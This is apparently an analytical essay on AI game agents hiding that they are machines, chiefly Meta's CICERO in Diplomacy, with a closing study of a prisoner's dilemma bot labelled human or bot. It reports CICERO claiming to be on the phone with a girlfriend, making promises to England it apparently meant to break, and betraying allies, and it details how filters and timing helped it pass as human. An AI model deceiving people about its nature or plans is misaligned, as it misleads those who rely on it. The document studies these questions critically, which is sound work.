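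Playing without notice did not give DeepMind a properly blind test in Go, because the professionals suspected a machine anyway. DeepMind could argue that a notice like the one given to StarCraft players would have ruined the test, since there are few top Go professionals and an unbeaten newcomer would have been an obvious candidate for AlphaGo. The StarCraft ladder had about 90,000 ranked players, so knowing that AlphaStar was playing a few games revealed almost nothing about the next match. For Go, DeepMind could have asked a group of professionals in advance to play a series of anonymous opponents, some human and some not. That would have taken longer to organise, but the players would have known what they were agreeing to.

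Meta later used an unmarked account for CICERO's anonymous league games too, but in Diplomacy the program also had to write to its human opponents.

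## CICERO played Diplomacy without telling opponents it was a machine

CICERO had to hold private conversations with six opponents in every game, and it needed some of them to help it.

### How Diplomacy works

Seven players each play one of the European powers of 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Each centre a player holds supports one army or fleet, so capturing a centre usually gains the player a unit. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, but most games end before anyone reaches 18.

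In the spring and autumn of each game year, players talk privately, always in pairs, and then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

Suppose France orders an army from Burgundy into Munich, where Germany has an army. The result is a standoff, and neither army moves. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the French attack, the attack is two against one and the German army has to leave. France cannot make Italy give that order, because no agreement in Diplomacy is binding. France also cannot see before the deadline whether Italy has given it, and Italy may have promised Germany not to support the attack.

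A player whom nobody wants to help therefore makes little progress, however well they read the board.

### Forty games in a blitz league

Meta entered CICERO in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could finish a game within two hours. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022 it played 40 games against 82 different people. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 per game.

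The games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player received a share of the score proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. For example, a player with 10 centres facing six opponents with 4 each would get 100/196, or 51%. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates CICERO's advantage, because the seven shares always add up to 100%, so whatever CICERO gained also lowered its opponents' average. CICERO scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that each player would get from an even split.

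CICERO ranked tenth among the 83 players by average score, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, only one did better. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

Players could not see each other's usernames during a game. This mattered because 45 of the 82 players met CICERO more than once, and two played it eleven times, according to the list of scores. With usernames hidden, a player could not easily tell that Austria in one game and Turkey in the next were the same opponent, or compare how the two wrote.

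### Why Meta did not tell the players

webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research also tells users that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), an outside commentary named after Meta's research group, reads the site's terms as a warning that players might meet a program. If so, it was a weak warning. Someone who reads that certain modes include AI agents could reasonably conclude that the other modes do not. The researchers knew that they could have said more and chose not to.

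In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that CICERO was a machine. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human among players who had not been told about it. They also expected disclosure to make a fair evaluation harder, because people treat artificial conversation partners differently from other people, and in Diplomacy that difference would directly affect the score. They thought players would try to identify the program and then be biased towards or against cooperating with it, especially in a study that compared people with machines.

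Meta's researchers had some evidence for this from their earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without dialogue, in which a number of players commented that they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. They often couldn't, because they had only its moves to go on. But they evidently knew or suspected that a program was playing, and that was enough to make them look for it. To prevent this, Meta had to leave CICERO's opponents unaware that a program was playing.

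The two reasons require different degrees of secrecy. Researchers can test whether a program passes as human even when its opponents know they might meet a machine, as AlphaStar's did, and this is the harder test. Players need to suspect nothing only if the aim is to prevent biased treatment.

That worry was also more serious for Meta than for DeepMind, because a notice to a small Diplomacy league could have led players to look for the machine in every game. Meta could still have asked the league's members for permission before the season, without saying which games would include CICERO. Some players would probably have looked for it, and its score might have dropped.

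CICERO therefore scored 25.8% against opponents who had been given no reason to think it was a program. Meta ran no games in which CICERO was labelled as a machine, so we do not know how it would have scored in them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* adds that the original trial left it unclear whether CICERO owed its success to its language or to its strategy. Unless we can separate those two, we cannot say how many points came from being taken for a person.

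The same caution applies to the claim in Meta AI's announcement (2022) that people often favoured working with CICERO over other human participants. They may have, but they were choosing between players who all appeared to be human. Their choices are evidence that CICERO was a good partner, but not that people would prefer a partner they knew to be a machine.

### What the players learned afterwards

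When the team told the players about CICERO, it asked for their consent to publish their conversations with it and gave them ways to contact the researchers. But the players had no say in whether to take part. By then they had spent up to two hours on each game, and the tournament's runner-up had lost first place to CICERO.

The same supplement discusses how people might misuse programs like CICERO, for instance to talk someone out of money. One safeguard it mentions is requiring people to disclose bots used for commercial or political purposes. So Bakhtin and colleagues saw value in disclosure, but treated it as something that could wait until the research was over when the bot was playing a board game.

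Their paper states, in both the main text and the supplement, that opponents were not told CICERO was a machine. Meta's page for the general public is vaguer, describing the opponents as "82 anonymous human competitors", which is true but leaves out that they did not know about CICERO. Gizmodo put the concealment in its headline, *Meta’s ‘Cicero’ AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity*, and presented it as part of the achievement.

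### Which parts of CICERO helped it pass

CICERO's language model learned from human games that contained almost 13 million messages. It based each message it wrote on the conversation so far, the position on the board, recent orders and the moves that CICERO's planning component had selected. Each training example also included a rating from 1 to 5 for the player's strength. During the league, the team set this rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

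The model had no earlier conversation to set the tone for the first message of a game, so the team gave it two sample messages written by Diplomacy experts, and it matched their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, evaluators preferred the openings written this way 73% of the time.

All this made CICERO sound like a person, but Bakhtin and colleagues had a reason for it unrelated to disguise. In earlier research, programs that developed their own way of talking through self-play did well at their tasks but used language that people could not interpret. A Diplomacy program that talked like that would find no allies. Meta AI likewise presented talking "like a real person", including showing empathy, as a requirement of the game. A program whose opponents all knew it was a machine would have needed much the same training.

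The language model also contradicted itself, mentioned moves that had never happened and discussed impossible plans. The team therefore trained 16 classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, to tell real human messages from corrupted or machine-written versions. In the league, these classifiers rejected 53% of the messages the model proposed.

CICERO's messages passed through a filter that let through whatever resembled human writing. Its classifiers had learned from particular kinds of error, such as a wrong place name, a miscounted army or a reply that did not follow from the conversation. The stated aim was to avoid losing an ally's trust through nonsense, and to stop the model from imitating its own bad messages. Fewer blunders must also have made CICERO harder to recognise as a machine, as a side effect of making it a better player.

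#### The filter on personal talk

Another filter targeted the model's tendency to invent details about its personal life, previous or future games, and problems with the website. The model had learned to discuss these subjects because people often do on webDiplomacy, but it had no facts to base its remarks on. The team reviewed messages from self-play games, marked the ones with this problem and listed roughly 100 words and phrases to block. The supplement gives "timezone", "previous game" and "internet" as examples.

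In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from the first 15 league games, this list caught 10, or 0.8%. The figure doesn't show how many invented remarks the list missed.

This filter was also meant to prevent errors. If anything, it made the model less deceptive about its identity in one respect, because it blocked some false claims that implied it was human. It may also have helped hide that the model was a machine, since a player could otherwise have caught it referring to a previous game that never took place.

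#### When to write

In the supplement's descriptions of CICERO's components, Bakhtin and colleagues mention the risk of exposure as a machine only when they discuss message timing. They write that "an unnatural cadence of messages may reveal the agent's status as a non-human", and list this with other risks of writing too often, such as drifting into nonsense. Writing too rarely was also a problem, because a silent player gains few allies.

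The team trained a separate model on human games to predict whether a player would write to a particular opponent and how many seconds the player would wait first. The predicted delays might have made CICERO's timing look human, but they did not work well. The records did not show when each turn had begun and ended, and the model often scheduled messages just before the deadline or even after it. For the league, the team used the model only to decide whether CICERO should write. CICERO then sent its message after 15 seconds, or later if it needed more time to plan and compose it.

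A person could plausibly take 15 to 30 seconds to type a short message, but the team had replaced timing learned from people with this delay, which let CICERO say more. In simulated games, the change led it to send about four times as many messages. The team added other rules that made CICERO more talkative, including one that had it try to message every other player at the start of each turn in the first two game years. Strong human players also write a lot, with the top 5% sending almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player.

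CICERO talked to its opponents in parallel, using a separate computer for each. No person can type to several people at once, so this was one of the clearest signs that CICERO was a machine. Opponents could not see it because the rules keep talks private, and each saw only their own conversation.

### Did anybody notice?

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that CICERO passed as a human player in all 40 games, because no message during play indicated that anyone believed they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player said in the chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead the other players in the league to identify CICERO.

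This is a fairly weak test of whether people took CICERO for human. Nobody asked the players to guess, and most people do not raise the question unprompted in a five-minute negotiation. A player who did suspect CICERO would have had little reason to tell it. In the earlier experiments, the players who tried to identify the program wanted to attack it, and someone with that plan would be more likely to tell the other people in the game. The paper does not report whether the researchers also checked the messages that people sent to each other. The next section covers the guesses that players made in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

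The short negotiation periods probably also helped CICERO pass as human. It still sent some messages that were wrong or contradicted its own plans. In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then said that it was "not a fan" of that move. When Italy protested that the idea had been Austria's, CICERO replied that everything was fine. A player with two minutes left may well put such a reply down to haste. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that players didn't realize CICERO was a machine because they were short of time and people occasionally make similar mistakes. They suggest that games with longer negotiations would be a harder test, because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

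So the trial supports only the conclusion that CICERO was not obviously enough a machine for anyone to say so during fast games with hidden usernames, where players had no particular reason to look for one.

### The girlfriend message

After CICERO's server failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Park and colleagues quote its reply as "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]". The brackets show that they changed the last word, which was probably an abbreviation.

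They took the exchange from Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, who made it public in 2022. They give a game number for two other conversations they reproduce, but not for this one, so we cannot tell from their account whether it comes from one of the 40 league games or what happened later in the game.

Park and colleagues suggest that the reply may have raised the player's trust. This is plausible, because ten minutes is a long silence in a game with five-minute turns, and an ordinary excuse makes it seem harmless.

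CICERO may have written the message because of that effect, or it may have been imitating people, who give reasons from their own lives when someone asks where they were. The language model's input included the time since the last message, so it could have registered the gap. But the input did not include the fact that its servers had failed, or that it was a program and the other players were human, so nothing in the input gave it a secret to protect.

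CICERO's planning component learned through self-play in games without messages. The language model was never rewarded for messages that won over an opponent, whereas Pluribus was in effect rewarded for bluffs that won chips.

CICERO may have sent the message about the girlfriend partly because it was useful. A filter estimated how each of eight possible messages would affect the recipient's next orders and, if the estimates differed enough, threw out the three worst. The team set it up to apply about 15% of the time. If the filter was active here, it could have removed replies that seemed likely to make the player less cooperative and kept the one about the girlfriend. But it worked with predicted moves on the board and did not represent whether the recipient thought CICERO was human.

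The list of blocked words may also have played a part. The most natural excuse, and one close to the truth, would have been that the internet had gone down, but "internet" was on the list. If the filter was already running in that game, it would have blocked that excuse, while the remark about the girlfriend evidently got through.

Experiments could help separate the two explanations. The simplest is to give the language model the same conversation many times, with the message filter on in some runs and off in others. If it invents personal excuses equally often either way, imitation is enough to explain them. Researchers could also vary whether the same question comes from a valuable ally or a hopeless enemy. More excuses for the ally would not prove much by themselves, because people probably also take more trouble to explain themselves to allies. It would be more telling if CICERO's excuses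 depended more on what it stood to gain than human players' excuses do.

Another test would be to add an earlier message in which the player says they know they are talking to a program. A system that had planned to hide that it was a machine should then stop pretending to be human, since it could no longer gain anything by it. One that was only continuing the conversation in a typical way might still mention a girlfriend, or might joke about being a bot, as a person accused of being one would.

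Testing whether the excuse raised trust would require many such exchanges and a record of whether players who received a personal excuse then supported CICERO more often than those who received no explanation. Outsiders could attempt some of these tests, because Meta AI has published CICERO's code and offers researchers access to the model on request. However, the human messages it learned from remain private, which makes the comparison with real players difficult for anyone outside the project.

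From what is known so far, imitation is the better explanation of why CICERO wrote the message, though the message may still have made the player trust it more. But the false claim was not purely an accident. The team knew that the model invented details about its personal life and had built a filter to catch them, yet it had the model play with people who did not know they were talking to a machine. The same reply would not have fooled them if they had known.

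## Whether CICERO lied about its plans

A false promise of support or peace can harm a Diplomacy player more than CICERO's remark about a girlfriend. Meta's team said CICERO did not intentionally lie about its plans, while Park and colleagues called it an expert liar. Deciding who is right requires knowing what CICERO was planning when it wrote a given message.

### How a plan became a message

Before each message, CICERO's planning component chose a set of orders for its own units and a set to seek from the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues call these orders the message's intents. The language model then wrote text to match them. If the intents included moving England's fleet from London to the North Sea, for example, the model might write "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

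The planning component chose CICERO's own orders by predicting what the other players would do, given the board and the conversations so far, and looking for the best response. For the message's recipient, it considered orders that the player was likely to give and that a person might plausibly propose at that point, then picked whichever helped CICERO most.

The language model had to learn how messages relate to orders from human games, in which people lie. A player might write "I'll support you into Holland" and then attack the recipient. If the team had paired such a message with the player's real orders, the model would have learned to promise support when CICERO planned to attack. The team instead paired each message with the orders its writer seemed to be promising.

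They estimated those orders with another model, which predicted a player's moves from the conversation. To stop lies from distorting its predictions, they left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". When labelling a message, they also added lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would predict orders that matched the message. On 194 test messages, the predicted orders included the ones the message mentioned 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version of the method.

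The liar's promise therefore stayed in the training data as an example of what to write when support really is planned. During play, CICERO gave the language model the orders it actually planned for the current turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues say "maximizes Cicero's honesty". Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% for a version of the model without intents.

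### What the filters removed

One filter was designed to reject messages that contradicted CICERO's plan. It estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders would seem to someone reading the conversation before and after the message was added, and rejected the message if it made those orders seem noticeably less likely. For example, if CICERO planned to enter Munich, the filter should reject a promise to stay out. In a trial on 1,013 messages, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the plan, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions but also rejected 24% of the other messages.

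The value filter, which may have played a part in the girlfriend message, dealt with the problem that an honest player who announces an attack helps the victim defend against it. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to revealing in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. The filter rated each candidate message by the score CICERO could expect if it carried out its planned orders and the recipient responded as predicted. It dropped the three lowest-rated messages only if the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least 0.7 percentage points of the total score, or by a factor of 1.1. CICERO then sent one of the remaining messages at random.

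Suppose CICERO, as France, plans to take Munich from Germany. "I'm coming for Munich" fits the plan but would lead Germany to defend the city, so the value filter would probably remove it. "I'll stay out of Munich" would leave Germany exposed, but it contradicts the plan, so the other filter should remove it. "What are you doing about England?" passes both filters. Germany then learns nothing about the attack, although CICERO has not told it anything false.

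The filters could also fail in a way that favoured CICERO. In the trial, about a third of the contradictory messages got through the first filter. If one of these was a false promise that made the recipient less cautious, the value filter would tend to keep it, because it raised CICERO's expected score. It is unclear how often this happened. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed messages from five self-play games found no blocked contradiction that would have benefited CICERO. This suggests that useful lies were rare among the candidate messages, but five games are a small sample.

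### Promises that could lapse

CICERO recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and carried out the latest version at the deadline. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw, CICERO pulls back its fleet and begins to move its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, CICERO attacks Edinburgh. If England asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland as well, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

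Any sensible player adjusts to what others say. But CICERO had no rule that made it warn an earlier partner when the plan changed, and its promises had only a small influence on its final choice. It chose the orders with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(p),

where p is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that CICERO has made a promise and a person in its place would keep it with probability 60% and break it in one particular way with probability 6%. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln(10), or about 0.007. Breaking it is the better choice if that raises CICERO's expected share of the score by more than 0.7 percentage points, in a game where the average share is 14.3%.

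The calculation also left out much of what people lose when they betray someone. CICERO did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so it could not weigh a gain this turn against the trust it would lose.

CICERO's promises about later turns were even less closely tied to its plans. The planning component chose orders only for the current turn. For later moves, CICERO used a model that imitated human players, partly to save time and partly because the future position was uncertain. These predictions went no further than the next turn in which units could move. If CICERO promised lasting peace, it had no long-term plan that the promise could match or contradict.

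A promise from CICERO could also be out of date when it arrived. Each message took 10 to 30 seconds to write, and because a separate computer handled each conversation, a message that CICERO was already writing to England took no account of anything Germany sent in the meantime.

### What Meta's team claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues quote a stronger 2022 statement by Mike Lewis, one of the developers, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab".

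The team explained its view in a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official. According to a mirror of the thread, a member signing as AM wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents" but might change its planned moves. Andrew Goff, who contributed Diplomacy expertise, added that it only ever "lied" by accident, when it sent a message it meant and later changed its plan. In another answer, signed NB, the team said that CICERO always tried to maximise its own score, with a penalty for departing from human-like play.

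The mechanism largely supports this account of the current turn, but not the claim in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie. They had made lies less likely, but in their own tests, messages that contradicted CICERO's plan still got through.

The phrase "never intentionally backstab" is harder to defend. If it means that CICERO did not plan an attack while promising peace, it is a claim about honesty. But in Diplomacy, stabbing someone usually means attacking an ally, and CICERO's planning component could choose to do that because attacking had a higher expected score. It would be odd to call such an attack unintentional just because the plan had changed only a minute earlier.

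Park and colleagues test whether a player meant a commitment when making it and whether the player then kept it. CICERO's developers openly said that it sometimes did not keep its commitments, so refuting them requires evidence that a promise was false from the start, not just that it was broken.

### The North Sea promise

In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it allied with England.

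This is a good argument against Goff's explanation that CICERO made an honest promise and later changed its plan. It does not quite rule out that the plan changed twice. A friendly exchange with England could have shifted CICERO's plan towards defence, and the next exchange with Germany could have shifted it back.

But the promise could also have got through without any change of plan. CICERO promised to help if somebody invaded. This did not specify an order for the current turn, so it might not have made CICERO's planned orders look less likely, and it could have passed the first filter. If the invasion was not due until the following turn, the language model had only a prediction of CICERO's later orders to work from. The value filter might even have favoured the promise, since it gave England a reason to leave the sea undefended. The language model's input included CICERO's conversation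 with Germany, so CICERO was not missing the relevant information.

The second explanation seems likelier because it doesn't require two well-timed reversals. If so, CICERO misrepresented its intention when it made the promise, and misled England from the start. Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that CICERO planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that its victim would leave themselves undefended. But the planning component chose orders for units, and the value filter compared messages that the language model had already written. Neither devised a false alliance and then carried it out over several messages.

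CICERO's intents when it wrote to England would help to settle the question. If they included the attack, the promise was false when CICERO made it. If they had England and France cooperating, Goff's explanation would hold in a weaker form, because CICERO would have been sincere but changed its plan too quickly for that sincerity to help England much. Park and colleagues base their case on the messages, which show what CICERO told each player and in what sequence, but not which moves it was planning at the time.

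### The broken pacts

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both would keep free of units, and then quickly proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Here the promise came first, so CICERO may have changed its plan in between. Even if it did, England was no better off, because it still believed in an agreement that CICERO had dropped.

In the other case, CICERO was playing Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, then later attacked Russia. When the player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

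That sounds like an honest account of a change of plan, and it resembles how CICERO worked, since the planning component predicted other players' moves and responded to them. If it came to predict a Russian attack, its plan could well have changed to striking first. But the reply is poor evidence that this happened. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave CICERO little control over explanations of its actions, and that the language model was bad at explaining complicated moves. The model may have written a typical excuse for a stab, just as it probably wrote a typical excuse when it mentioned a girlfriend.

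CICERO broke a commitment by attacking Russia, but nothing in Park and colleagues' account shows that it was planning the attack when it made the agreement. A non-aggression pact also covers more turns than CICERO planned for, so it may not have had any real plan to keep the peace either.

Park and colleagues conclude that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" when they no longer served its goal of winning. A few selected exchanges can show that CICERO sometimes did this, but not how often, or whether it did so more than people do. Park and colleagues also say deception helped it win the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It might have won anyway, because it was a very strong tactical player.

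### Twenty-four games with players who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives some of the missing rates. Researchers from the University of Maryland and three other institutions ran 24 games between people and CICERO, in which the people played for over 200 hours in total. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the other places. People held 69 of the 168 places, and CICERO held 99.

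Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they planned. They then marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They also guessed which opponents were machines. The people and the copies of CICERO exchanged 27,665 messages.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it had about four of the seven places in an average game. It would have won around 14 if all the players had been equally good.

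To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program on 5,054 human-labelled sentences to turn messages into structured descriptions of the moves they mentioned. If France agreed to move to Spain and then ordered something else, the program counted a broken commitment. To find persuasion, it identified players who had entered one plan before the talks, received a different suggestion and then followed it. CICERO's intents served as its initial plan.

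| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. But it sent almost twice as many messages, about 205 per player per game compared with 107 for people. In an average game, each copy of CICERO therefore broke 1.3 commitments and each person 1.4, a difference a human opponent would hardly have noticed.

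These counts are rough. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39 broken commitments, of which experts confirmed 20, and it missed another 8. The comparison between people and CICERO still holds if the program made the same mistakes with both, but it may not have, because the two write differently and the program sometimes misread short answers such as "Sure".

It also looked only for specific moves and checked no further back than the previous message, so it missed promises about relationships, such as an offer of an alliance. It might have missed the non-aggression pact with Russia too. The low rate for CICERO therefore doesn't contradict the cases that Park and colleagues found.

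It also doesn't show how many of the 53 broken commitments to people were lies. The program compared messages with final orders, so it treated false promises and changes of plan alike. The researchers had CICERO's intents, which could help separate the two, but used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each promise with CICERO's plan at the time would be a better test of Goff's claim.

### Who lied, and who seemed to

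The human players labelled 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to CICERO and 45 to other people. The study reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages the players sent, a sixfold difference that partly reflects how many more messages they sent to CICERO, more than twice as many as to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to people, so their rate of lying to CICERO was between two and three times as high.

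CICERO could not label its own lies, so there is no figure for it equivalent to the one for people. The researchers base their conclusion that people are more deceptive than CICERO on the broken commitments.

The players, however, marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. They were poor at detecting lies, though. Of the 162 messages from people that they marked as lies, only five were among the 45 that the senders had labelled as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have found about three. The players evidently distrusted CICERO more, but that doesn't mean it lied to them more.

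CICERO's muddled writing may have contributed to the distrust. Lee, in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that what CICERO writes over a game is "garbage" and does not reflect what it is doing. The study's rate of broken commitments can still be low, because a player who seldom mentions specific plans will rarely break a commitment. Among the human messages that people labelled for the detection program, about half of the utterances mentioned no planned move.

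### How much the talk mattered

If CICERO's messages had little effect on its results, any lies among them cannot have won it many games. To measure that effect, the researchers ran 180 games in which seven copies of CICERO played each other. In each game, four copies sent no messages. The other three could send ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the last 60.

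Messages about moves gained the most, but only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. CICERO's tactics mattered much more than what it wrote to other copies of itself.

People might respond to messages in ways that CICERO does not. Messages also played a larger role in Meta's own simulations. Against six programs that imitated human players, CICERO scored 32.0% when it could send messages and 13.7% when it could not. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the imitators were easy to exploit, because they became friendlier when they received more messages, whatever the messages contained. But even against six normal copies of CICERO, a copy that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5%, below the 14.3% that an even split among the seven players would give.

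The 2022 league also provides some evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues compared CICERO's actual orders with those it would have given before each turn's negotiations. After the talks, an average of 2.6 support orders per game between CICERO and another player matched the supported player's move, up from about 2.1. The human players averaged 3.5. Talking helped CICERO coordinate with people, though less than it helped them coordinate with each other.

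None of these tests isolates the effect of a false promise. To do that, researchers could let CICERO play people with and without a stricter filter against contradictory messages, and compare its scores.

### Why these players could find the machine

In the 2022 league, no message during play showed that anyone had recognised CICERO. In the later study, players got better at identifying it as each game went on. The researchers gave players a score that combined the share of their accusations that were correct with the share of the machines they found, where 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. People playing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77.

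The researchers call this reliable identification, but the final score is less impressive than it looks. About two-thirds of each human player's opponents were CICERO. If the score counts machines as the targets, a player who called every opponent a machine would get about 0.8. The players were not very confident either. In a survey with 42 responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

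Still, their behaviour suggests that they could often tell the difference, since they lied to CICERO more than to people and believed it less. They had several advantages over the league's players. One was that the researchers had told them a machine was taking part and asked them to guess, so they could treat a strange message as a possible clue and not just a sign of haste.

They could also compare several copies of CICERO in the same game, whereas a league player met one among five other people. If four opponents wrote constantly and in a similar style, that suggested they were CICERO. Turns lasted ten minutes instead of five, which gave CICERO more time to contradict itself and people more time to notice. CICERO was also well known by then, and some players had met it before and were better at spotting it.

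The study changed all of these conditions together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most.

Knowing about the machine may also have affected the other results. People followed 10.9% of CICERO's suggestions and 21.1% of those from other people. CICERO may have made worse suggestions, or players may have rejected good ones because they thought a machine had sent them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether players believed the partner was a machine.

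## A prisoner's dilemma experiment that mislabelled bots as people

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same program, described either truthfully as a bot or falsely as a person, and compared how often people cooperated with it. The game is far simpler than Diplomacy and gives each player only two possible moves.

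### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

In each round, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, used the standard scores in a later experiment:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

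As in any prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does. Repetition can give a player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects once, and defects in every round after that. Defecting gains the player 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

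Endless defection is also an equilibrium, because a player whose partner always defects can only lose by cooperating. Whether two players cooperate therefore depends partly on what each expects of the other, and a "human" or "bot" label could change that expectation.

### The 2019 experiment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The experiment ran in five sessions between December 2017 and January 2018, and each person played at least 50 rounds with one partner. Of these people, 350 played with another participant and 348 with a program called S++. Before the game, the researchers told each player either that the partner was human or that it was a bot, and what they said was false for about half the players.

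S++ is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour according to the payoffs it receives. It tracks an "aspiration level", a target payoff per round that starts at 3, the score for mutual cooperation. It keeps its strategy while its payoffs meet that level and tries others when they fall short. In practice it rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The team chose it because it had outperformed other algorithms in simulations and could learn within a few rounds, whereas many learning programs need thousands.

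After the game, the researchers asked players to recall what they had been told about their partner. Ten got it wrong, and the team excluded them and their partners. This confirmed that the remaining players remembered the label, but not that they believed it.

The paper's main text describes players being randomly assigned to four groups. According to the methods summary, however, the first two people to sign up played each other, the third played a bot, and the pattern repeated. That would put twice as many people in human pairs as in games with a bot, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so the summary cannot describe the whole procedure.

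### What the label did to cooperation

Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with people, taking both labels together. The paper shows the four separate groups only as curves over the 50 rounds, without printing an average for each. It does put the drop when S++ was identified as a bot at about ten percentage points. If the label made the same difference with human partners, the overall averages imply roughly these rates:

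| Actual partner | Label | Players | Estimated cooperation | Course of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Human (false) | 160 | 51% | Roughly steady |
| S++ | Bot (true) | 188 | 41% | Roughly steady |
| Human | Human (true) | 170 | 46% | Declined |
| Human | Bot (false) | 180 | 36% | Declined |

S++ drew more cooperation than real people did when the researchers called it human, and less when they called it a bot. The correctly labelled bot eventually drew as much cooperation as the correctly labelled humans, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen so far.

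The main statistical test was a regression on every decision in the game, allowing for differences between players and between sessions. Players cooperated less with a partner they had been told was a bot (z = −3.5, p < 0.001). Cooperation declined over the rounds (z = −8.2), but much less with S++ than with people (z = 8.3). Apart from this slower decline, S++ and human partners did not differ significantly overall. The advantage of S++ came mostly from sustaining cooperation, which declined more between pairs of people.

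This regression had no term for whether the label mattered more for bots than for people, so the estimates in the table are less reliable for human partners than for S++.

The researchers also analysed each of the first three rounds separately. The label had no significant effect in round 1. The odds of cooperating were about 60% higher with a supposed human than with a supposed bot in round 2 (coefficient 0.47, standard error 0.16), and about 50% higher in round 3 (0.40, standard error 0.16). For rounds 2 and 3, the researchers controlled for how often the partner had cooperated so far.

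The round 1 estimate (0.13, standard error 0.15) is too imprecise to show whether players began without prejudice and developed it after seeing the first move. It is compatible with no effect and with one as large as in round 3.

### Why experience did not close the gap

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people did not recover from their bias against bots, even after many rounds with a cooperative one. In the regression, the effect of the label did not change significantly as the game went on.

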